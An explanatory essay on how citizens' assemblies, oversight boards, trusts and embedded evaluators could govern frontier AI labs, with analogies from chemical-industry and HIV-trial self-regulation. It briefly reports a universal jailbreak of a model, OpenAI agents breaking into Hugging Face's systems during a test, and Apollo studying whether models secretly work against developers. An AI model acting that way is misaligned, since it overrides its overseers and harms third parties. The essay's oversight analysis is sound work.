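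The 447 participants met online in 44 rooms of about ten. AI software showed transcripts, reminded quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each room had to agree on proposals that everyone in it could live with, so the most drastic ones "never rise above the table level", as Tang puts it. A language model combined the rooms' proposals the same day. The resulting package would label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people), and slow down services that did not comply. According to Tang, 85% agreed with the package and the other 15% said they could live with it.

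Legislators from several parties then passed the law. Tang reports that impersonation advertisements on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94% by 2025. Tang convened the assembly, so the figure is not independent. It also compares Taiwan only with itself, so it cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else the platforms did that year.

Taiwan's assembly had two advantages over Meta's forums. Its convener could impose the recommendations on the platforms, whereas Meta was asking the public how it should restrain itself. Its subject was also less divisive, because almost nobody defends fraudulent advertisements. The rule that everyone at a table must agree on an idea would work less well for deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept. If one person at the table rejected a proposal to stop AI development, it would disappear from the record even if a third of the assembly privately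 supported it.

### A global assembly to set the pace

Tang and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, made a much more ambitious proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared on September 23. Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Landemore and Tang think that this agreement cannot stop the race, and that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both the labs and national governments, could help. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

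1. Each lab, and each of the American and Chinese governments, would be better off in a shared slowdown than in a race.
2. They race because none of them trusts the others to slow down too.
3. They would slow down if they had assurance about one another, which requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe.
4. Evaluators whom the labs engage, and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds, cannot be that witness.
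5. An assembly independent of labs and governments could be.

Game theorists call the situation in the first two steps a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted by a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them prefer the stag, so a hunter who trusts the others will wait for it.

Whether a player should slow down depends heavily on how much it trusts its rivals. In an invented example, slowing down is worth 10 to each player if everyone does it and nothing otherwise, while racing is worth 6 whatever the others do. Slowing down is then the better choice if there is more than a 60% chance that everyone else will too. With five rivals who are each 90% reliable, that chance is only 59% (0.9 to the fifth power), so a sensible player races. If assurance raises each rival's reliability to 95%, the chance rises to 77% and the same player slows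 down.

### Whether the race is a stag hunt

The argument depends on those payoffs. If racing while everyone else slows down were worth 12 instead of 6, each player would do better by racing whatever the others did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting a rival only makes racing more tempting. Assurance also fails if a player thinks the danger is exaggerated and values a shared slowdown at 5.

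Leaders' statements don't settle which game they are in. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei wants democratic labs to slow down no further than America's lead over China allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. A stag hunter who no longer trusted the others to cooperate would say the same, but so would someone who simply valued the lead. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, which suggests he puts a low value on the stag. China's foreign ministry warned about fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's support for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

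The stag hunt therefore seems to fit the race between American labs, whose leaders say publicly that they want to go slower, better than it fits the race between the two governments. This is a serious gap, because Landemore and Tang regard the international race as the labs' best excuse for the domestic one. An assembly could narrow the gap if its hearings persuaded governments that the danger was real, but doing so would be different from providing assurance.

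### Whether anyone can verify the pace

A witness can reassure a rival only if there is something to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September 2026 discussion of the pacing proposals, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. Outside evaluation has a similar problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to be sure that test results apply much beyond the settings in which the tests were run. Even with some non-public data, METR and Anthropic found it hard to say whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

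These problems make verification imprecise but not useless. A rule against starting a training run above a certain size is easier to check than a rule about how quickly capabilities improve, though it may control less of what matters. Access is the larger obstacle. NPR reports that companies promised at the White House in September to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Those companies were all American, so their promises don't let anyone see what a Chinese lab is doing.

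The objection to evaluators hired by the labs is well founded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports. California has since passed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. If those laws work, American labs might get credible information about one another's conduct without any assembly. The objection would still apply between governments, because Beijing would have little reason to trust a verifier that California had approved.

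### Whether an assembly could be the witness

An assembly might be more credible than a paid evaluator because its members would have no contract to lose and would come from both China and the United States. Some Chinese and American officials would still distrust it. If organisers filled 100 seats in proportion to world population, about 17 members would be Chinese and four American. American officials could object to this imbalance and to the likelihood that Chinese members would be afraid to contradict their government. Giving the two countries equal seats would resolve only the first objection.

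To act as witnesses, assembly members would also need to know what happened. Randomly chosen people cannot inspect a training run, so they would have to rely on evaluators, and the members' credibility would depend on the evaluators' access and honesty. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) had already suggested the usual division of work in August, in which assemblies judge how much risk is acceptable rather than diagnose urgent technical incidents.

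Under that division of work, the assembly would set the thresholds and evaluators would report whether a lab had kept to them. This answers the half of Landemore and Tang's complaint that is about labs defining the thresholds themselves. It doesn't settle who would hire the evaluators, which would probably have to be done by an international agency or a group of states.

Most published criticism concerns Landemore's wider case for government by lot. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of her recent book, argues that she tries to rescue the democratic idea by "wringing the democracy out of it". The objection also applies to a global assembly, since the billions of people not selected could not vote its members out. It is weaker if the assembly only advises, as Landemore seems to expect. Her August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, compares a global AI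 constitution with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by violating.

Landemore adds that countries and companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to preferential arrangements for chips. Those penalties would give outsiders real standing, but governments and chip companies would have to impose them, so the assembly would have to give up its strongest means of influence to stay independent of governments.

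### Who sets the question, who pays and how long it takes

Meta chooses the topics for its forums, selecting ones that are significant, difficult and broad. It considers a topic broad if the solutions affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", so whether to release a particular model would not qualify. Meta also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum.

Publicly run assemblies also depend on their funders. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) describes Belgium, where the German-speaking region has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019 and Brussels regularly seats 45 citizens with 15 members of its parliament. These assemblies rely on political institutions for funding and legitimacy, their proposals are often non-binding, and elected politicians decide whether to adopt them. Most supporters the reporter interviewed consider this a strength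 because they want citizens to have a stronger voice within the existing system.

A global assembly would have no such host. Landemore asks technology companies and governments to fund it and the United Nations to convene the final assembly. The UN answers to its member states, including the two governments that the assembly would need to influence. To be independent, the assembly would probably need a mixture of funders, none of whom could close it alone, and would need to receive the money before it reached any conclusions.

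Her August plan relies on the labs' chatbots as well as their money. It starts with a consultation in which the chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. Landemore accepts that the models might distort the answers, citing an investigation by The Economist that found the models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries it compared. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies feeding into a global one. She thinks the first stage could produce a draft within months, but the full process would take years.

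In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a national council of 100 Americans chosen by lot. After a three-month briefing, they would serve two-year terms and select three model constitutions. A developer that adopted none of them could not sell to the federal government but could still sell to everyone else. If the briefing were full-time, it would take about 6,300 days of participants' time (100 people for 63 working days), roughly double the 3,090 days that 1,545 people gave to Meta's 2023 weekend forum. The council would involve far fewer people than the forum, but they would understand the issues far better. Federal purchasing would also give the council influence over developers that Meta's participants lacked, though only over how models behave.

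### Ruling on secret evidence

Small panels can sometimes deliberate on matters that depend on secret information. In American criminal cases involving classified material, a 1980 law allows the judge to give the jury an unclassified summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. A panel on AI could judge acceptable risk from similar summaries of a developer's confidential information, with someone outside the company checking that they were fair.

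The arrangement is harder to extend to a global assembly. A judge can punish a juror who leaks, but nobody has that authority over citizens of dozens of countries, some of whose governments would want to know what an American lab's unreleased model can do. Even a summary saying that a model had found a new way into protected computer systems would be valuable to them. Members could still use hypothetical cases to set a limit in advance, but they would have to rely on an evaluator to tell them whether a lab had stayed within it.

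## Oversight boards, trusts and outside reviewers

Evaluators of that kind need inside access. Since 2016, technology companies have been setting up bodies with some of this access and appointing mostly experts to them. The nine in the table range from a council that never met to a board whose rulings Meta must carry out. The last four listed have closed.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who funds it | What it may see | What it may do | What happened in a disagreement |
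|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the rest | A trust that Meta pays into and cannot revoke | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Overrule Meta on single posts; recommend policies | Meta removed a post but kept its author's account |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, consulting Anthropic | Trustees hold no stake in Anthropic | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Elect most directors; request outside reviews | None publicly known |
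| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors; Anthropic supplies access | Roughly what risk staff see | Publish without approval, with limited cuts | Anthropic was expected to revise its report |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | OpenAI | Varies; METR takes no fee | Material agreed for each project | Publish within agreed limits | Work has only begun |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | OpenAI | What OpenAI brings to it | Advise | OpenAI keeps the decision |
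| Google's AI council, 2019 | Google | Google | Nothing; it never met | Advise | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon | Axon | Products and plans before launch | Advise and publish reports | Nine members resigned; Axon paused the product |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018 | DeepMind | DeepMind; reviewers unpaid | Documents, contracts and staff | Commission audits; publish a yearly report | Closed when Google absorbed the unit |
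| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, 2016–2022 | Twitter | Members volunteered | What Twitter chose to share | Advise | Twitter closed it by email |

### Binding rulings on single posts

Meta's Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020, is the only body in the table that regularly overrules a company. Facebook and Instagram users who have used up Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to decide whether a post should stay up. The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and picks a few dozen. Meta has to carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta may reject the recommendations but has to reply publicly within 60 days.

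A Cambodian case shows the difference between the two powers. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with beatings in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up because it considered the video newsworthy. That June the Board ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him, so he kept his access to an audience of millions, which his opponents had most reason to fear.

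The Board's recommendations have had more effect on less political subjects. In early 2024 the Board considered a video edited to make President Biden seem to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say things they had not said, so the Board let the post stand but called the rule incoherent. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated material and stop removing it under that rule alone. By the Board's own count in 2025, Meta had implemented or reported progress on about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That figure gives a small clarification the same weight as a change of policy and includes work Meta had only started.

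Meta's largest decisions can still bypass the Board. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, when the new rules were already in force, the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing no assessment of the effects on human rights.

An AI developer could copy the binding part of this arrangement for individual decisions, such as whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request or close an account. Mistakes in these decisions are usually reversible, so a ruling is still useful months later. Binding rulings would be much less useful for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since the harm might be done before anyone appealed.

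### A trust that chooses the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but the disclosed arrangement doesn't let it directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trust disagreed with his judgment on a release, it would have to replace directors and hope that the new ones acted, and the release could happen before they did.

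In April 2026 the Trust gained some powers that it can use more quickly. It can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought it should at least do so next time. Using the power early, on a report that did not look alarming, would have made it easier to use later without signalling a crisis.

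Founders and shareholders can also bypass the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders amend the Trust's arrangements without its consent, with the required majority growing over time. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, and its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. He adds that the trustees look like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

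Whether the failsafe is a flaw depends on what people want from the Trust. It protects the company from five unelected trustees who might make very bad decisions, but it also leaves them with the most power when the founders broadly agree with them.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus says the Trust structure should balance stockholders' financial interests, the company's public mission and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Those affected people don't choose the trustees, who are proxies in the terms used earlier. Existing trustees pick new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which looks for experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Recent appointments include the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic expects Bernanke's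 knowledge of economic shocks to help it anticipate AI's effects on workers, but someone who had lost a job to AI would know other things about those effects.

### How outside review works at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reasonable outside safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report meets the redaction condition. Otherwise, a review happens if the Trust asks for one or the company chooses to have one.

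The procedure then has four steps:

1. Anthropic selects a reviewer with experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. The people doing the review, and their managers, may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust has to approve the choice.
2. Within a week of sending the report to the board and the Trust, Anthropic sends it to the reviewer with almost nothing removed. It may cut only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights.
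3. The reviewer has 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements, ways to reduce the risk, and whether the cuts in the public version are justified.
4. The reviewer may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

The weak point is timing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust, so a reviewer who keeps to the schedule can publish about five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report, and may require this later. Outside reviewers get evidence and the right to publish a dissent, but Anthropic does not promise to answer them or to hold a model back while the review continues.

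METR's review of the February 2026 report illustrates what those rights can achieve. The report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

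METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but that it had since been convinced by its own tests and by the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Some of this evidence came from the model's three months in public use. Such evidence is available only after a release, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to release a more dangerous model.

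The review seems to have changed the report's text but not its conclusion. METR published a review, then an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. For these reviews, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Few members of the public could have found the faulty survey count or known to look for it.

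### When the reviewer and the company disagreed about speed

The August report produced a sharper disagreement. METR's published reviews of it are dated October 20 and November 5, at least seven and nine weeks after the report appeared. On November 5 METR also published the results of a separate 11-week investigation, for which Anthropic had provided internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

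Readers could not check much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's cuts limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. METR said the removed material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster.

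McCandlish's reason is fair, since a faster race would increase the danger METR was describing. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and only people who have seen the material can say how much of it had to be removed for safety.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote publicly that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The reviewers don't deserve all the credit for this change, since the company had been preparing its own analysis. But METR's estimate was public by then, and Anthropic would have had to explain why it disagreed. Since the company now considers the threshold met, its next heavily redacted Risk Report should need an outside review whether or not the Trust requests one.

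### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

Until recently most outside testing was short and informal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with guaranteed access. This matters when a test finds a problem, because testers without guaranteed access have no right to check the fix. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no such right, took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

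In September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman wrote that this "is a great idea, and we will do the same", as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports. Anthropic and OpenAI had both started by mid-November, on rather different terms.

On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

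These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out narrow tests and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Anthropic compares the top tier to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. This comparison is a little generous because banks, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask their examiners to leave.

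OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, each for a limited project. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It had proposed a broader survey.
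- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's contract with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from staff statements. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

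Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, their contacts with staff are limited, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, who left OpenAI that autumn, recalled that he saw assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made at the White House in September.

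The circumstances of Balesni's departure make the evaluators' position look less secure. OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, says that Balesni and one of the other two believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, evaluators who depend on candid conversations will learn less if staff think they could be fired for speaking openly.

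### Who pays the reviewers

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

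Accenture would be an awkward choice to conduct the formal reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, and although it does not define the term, a business unit shared with Anthropic comes close to one. A weaker test in the policy warns against teams whose revenue and reputation depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A consulting firm of Accenture's size could pass that test and still have a great deal to lose.

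METR is more independent. It accepts no payment for its assessments and raised about $71 million in donor commitments in the six months to August 2026. But developers supply the access and computing credits it uses for tests and research, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could invite a different evaluator next time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, that people wait before moving between a lab and an auditing firm, and that a separate body audit the auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company being audited. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more auditing, although the proposed safeguards would also bind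 them.

The paper rates audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, and placed the best existing practice at the first level. Embedded evaluators go somewhat beyond the first level because they see more for themselves, but even six evaluators see only a small part of a company that runs thousands of experiments.

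### Four bodies that closed

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI, whose eight members were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. One member withdrew, and Google closed the council nine days after announcing it. Google chose the members without any process that employees or the public could identify, so it had no principled way to defend its choice.

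In 2016 DeepMind, which Google already owned, recruited nine unpaid people to scrutinise its health projects, including an app that warned hospital doctors about kidney injuries. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind records of about 1.6 million patients for the app, and the UK's data regulator later found that the trust had broken data protection law. The reviewers could question staff, read contracts, commission audits and publish their findings in an annual report. In their 2018 report, they urged DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company. That November Google announced that it would take over the health team, and the panel, which had no means of continuing after the reorganisation, ended.

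Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was a group of about 100 civil society organizations and experts working on issues such as child safety and suicide prevention. After Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dissolved the council by email in December 2022, shortly before a scheduled meeting. Three members had resigned a few days earlier, saying that users were becoming less safe.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is the only one of these companies that suffered any harm when board members left. Its AI ethics board persuaded it in 2019 not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. The board objected publicly.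 Axon paused the project within days, but nine members resigned anyway because they no longer trusted the company to listen.

Resignation worked at Axon because the members were well known, the product was easy to picture and the press was already interested. But a board can use that form of pressure only once. A body with a contractual right to a short delay could have made the same objection and remained in place to raise later ones.

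### Whether affected people have gained the same rights

Outside experts' rights have grown quickly. In early 2026 METR was reviewing one report at a time, and by October its staff had desks at Anthropic. People affected by the decisions have gained much less, and those who do take part often do so by another route.

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is the clearest example of affected people's absence from these bodies. OpenAI announced it in October 2025, seven weeks after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. The eight members were researchers and clinicians in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and the effects of technology on children. Critics objected that none specialised in suicide prevention. OpenAI said it would also consult a network of doctors and that it remained responsible for its own decisions.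 It did not reserve a seat for a family bereaved by suicide.

DeepMind's health panel included someone close to that position. Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, had campaigned for safer surgery since his wife died after a routine procedure. He served as an expert on how mistakes happen in hospitals, and one person cannot represent 1.6 million patients. His presence suggests that experts and affected people are less distinct groups than the membership lists imply.

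Unlike the other arrangements, Meta's lets ordinary users request a review themselves. The Oversight Board accepts only a tiny fraction of these requests, but it chooses the cases, so Meta cannot screen out embarrassing ones.

Recent accidents have created another opening for affected parties to take part in outside review. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic now says it is in early discussions about independent evaluation with several organisations, including Hugging Face, so a company attacked by another developer's model may soon help to examine Anthropic's. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and a strong commercial interest in AI, so it is not typical of those harmed by AI, but its case suggests that a developer can treat having been harmed as a qualification for evaluating its models.

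Employee-level access would be the wrong right to give most affected people, because reading training logs takes years of practice. A bereaved parent with that access would probably find nothing. Three other rights that experts or trustees now hold would transfer more easily to affected people.

People need no technical skill to request a review. Anthropic publishes two to four Risk Reports a year, and a panel of affected people could be given the right to demand an outside review of one section a year. This would add at most one review to the company's annual work, and METR or a similar organisation would handle the secret material. The panel could choose the section that worried it most, and the reviewer would have to explain its findings to the panel in plain language.

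The panel could also share the Trust's right to approve reviewers. Most people can judge whether a firm that runs a joint business with the developer is likely to be frank, even if they cannot judge its technical skill. Limiting the panel's vote to conflicts of interest would keep it out of arguments about competence.

A right to put questions to the reviewer would be the easiest option to adopt. Anthropic's policy lists what a review must cover, and that list could include a few questions from outside the company. Communities with high rates of telephone fraud, for example, might ask whether anyone had tested a model's use in scams, which the Risk Reports' definition of catastrophe excludes. If the reviewer replied that no one had, Anthropic would not have to act, but the gap would be recorded in a document that investors and journalists read.

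Secrecy is a weaker objection to these rights than it may seem, because Anthropic's policy already requires the company to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Briefing three representatives under a confidentiality agreement would add about 1.5% to the number of people who know. The risk of a leak might grow by more than that, since the company has screened its employees and they have more to lose by leaking. But the representatives would seldom need the full report to exercise these rights.

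Choosing the representatives is harder. Google's council collapsed over a single appointment, and a developer that picked sympathetic families for a panel would deserve the same backlash. Advocacy groups could nominate candidates if several with different aims took part, and a lottery among the nominees would make it harder for the company or any one group to control the result. The members would also need pay and independent advice, which OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford. Members of Twitter's council worked unpaid for years before the company closed it by email.

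## Community panels and public seats in industries that regulate themselves

A company that sets up its own panel can close it, as Google and Twitter did. Some older industries have instead brought outsiders into programmes that cover many companies, and a few of these programmes have run long enough for researchers to measure their results. Chemical plants set up panels of neighbours. HIV researchers gave patients seats on the committees that plan drug trials. A timber-labelling organisation gives environmental and social groups two thirds of its votes, and the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers has more public members than brokers on its board. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning an industry body modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator.

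### Neighbours of chemical plants

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Canada's chemical producers launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. The code required plants to talk regularly with the people around them. Many did so through community advisory panels, which are standing groups of local people who meet with managers. American plants had more than 300 of these panels by the late 1990s.

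A typical panel had one or two dozen members, such as nearby residents, teachers, firefighters and perhaps a local environmentalist. The plant usually picked the first members and paid for the meetings. Members could question managers about smells, truck traffic and emergency plans, but they had no right to a written answer or to delay an expansion. Managers still had some reason to listen, because the plant could not easily move and needed permits from officials who answered to the same neighbours.

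Members of Responsible Care also promised to pollute less. Outsiders could check this because a 1986 law made American plants report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used the reports of 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the level expected for its size and industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than average for their industry, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

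Heavily polluting companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, might have improved slowly even without it, for example because their plants were older. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year, so member plants were three to four years behind similar non-member plants.

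The same two economists got a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and attracts press coverage, whereas routine emissions mostly hurt people downwind. If that explains the difference, self-regulation works best on harms that companies would also suffer themselves.

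These studies compare member companies with non-members, not plants with and without a panel, so none of them isolates the effect of the panels. Their results suggest that a signed code and several hundred panels were not enough to make members cut pollution faster. The two later studies cover only years when companies assessed themselves, before the association began requiring outside audits in the mid-2000s.

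### Activists and volunteers in HIV trials

American AIDS activists won their seats through protest and study. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how members of groups such as ACT UP taught themselves virology and trial design until they could argue with researchers about who should be allowed to enrol in trials and what should count as success. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and in October 1988 ACT UP protesters effectively shut its headquarters for a day.

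Researchers also needed the activists' cooperation, because a trial cannot run without volunteers. In early tests of the drug AZT, some volunteers had their pills analysed to find out whether they were placebos, and some shared pills with each other, which made the results harder to interpret. By the early 1990s activists sat on the planning committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the main federally funded network, and its research sites had community advisory boards.

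These boards comment on a trial's design, consent forms and recruitment plans, but they can't approve or stop it. An ethics committee has to approve the trial, and a small data monitoring board, which sees confidential results as they come in, can recommend ending it early.

American activists' seats did little for people in the countries where later trials took place. In 2004 researchers planned to enrol 960 sex workers in Cambodia in a trial to test whether tenofovir, an HIV treatment, could also prevent infection. The Women's Network for Unity, a sex workers' organisation, wanted long-term medical cover for side effects, and protesters raised the dispute at the international AIDS conference in Bangkok that July. In August Prime Minister Hun Sen stopped the trial before it had enrolled anyone.

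A similar trial in Douala, Cameroon, had already enrolled 400 women. Activists complained that the women received poor advice on avoiding infection and had no guarantee of treatment if they became infected, and the health ministry suspended the trial in February 2005.

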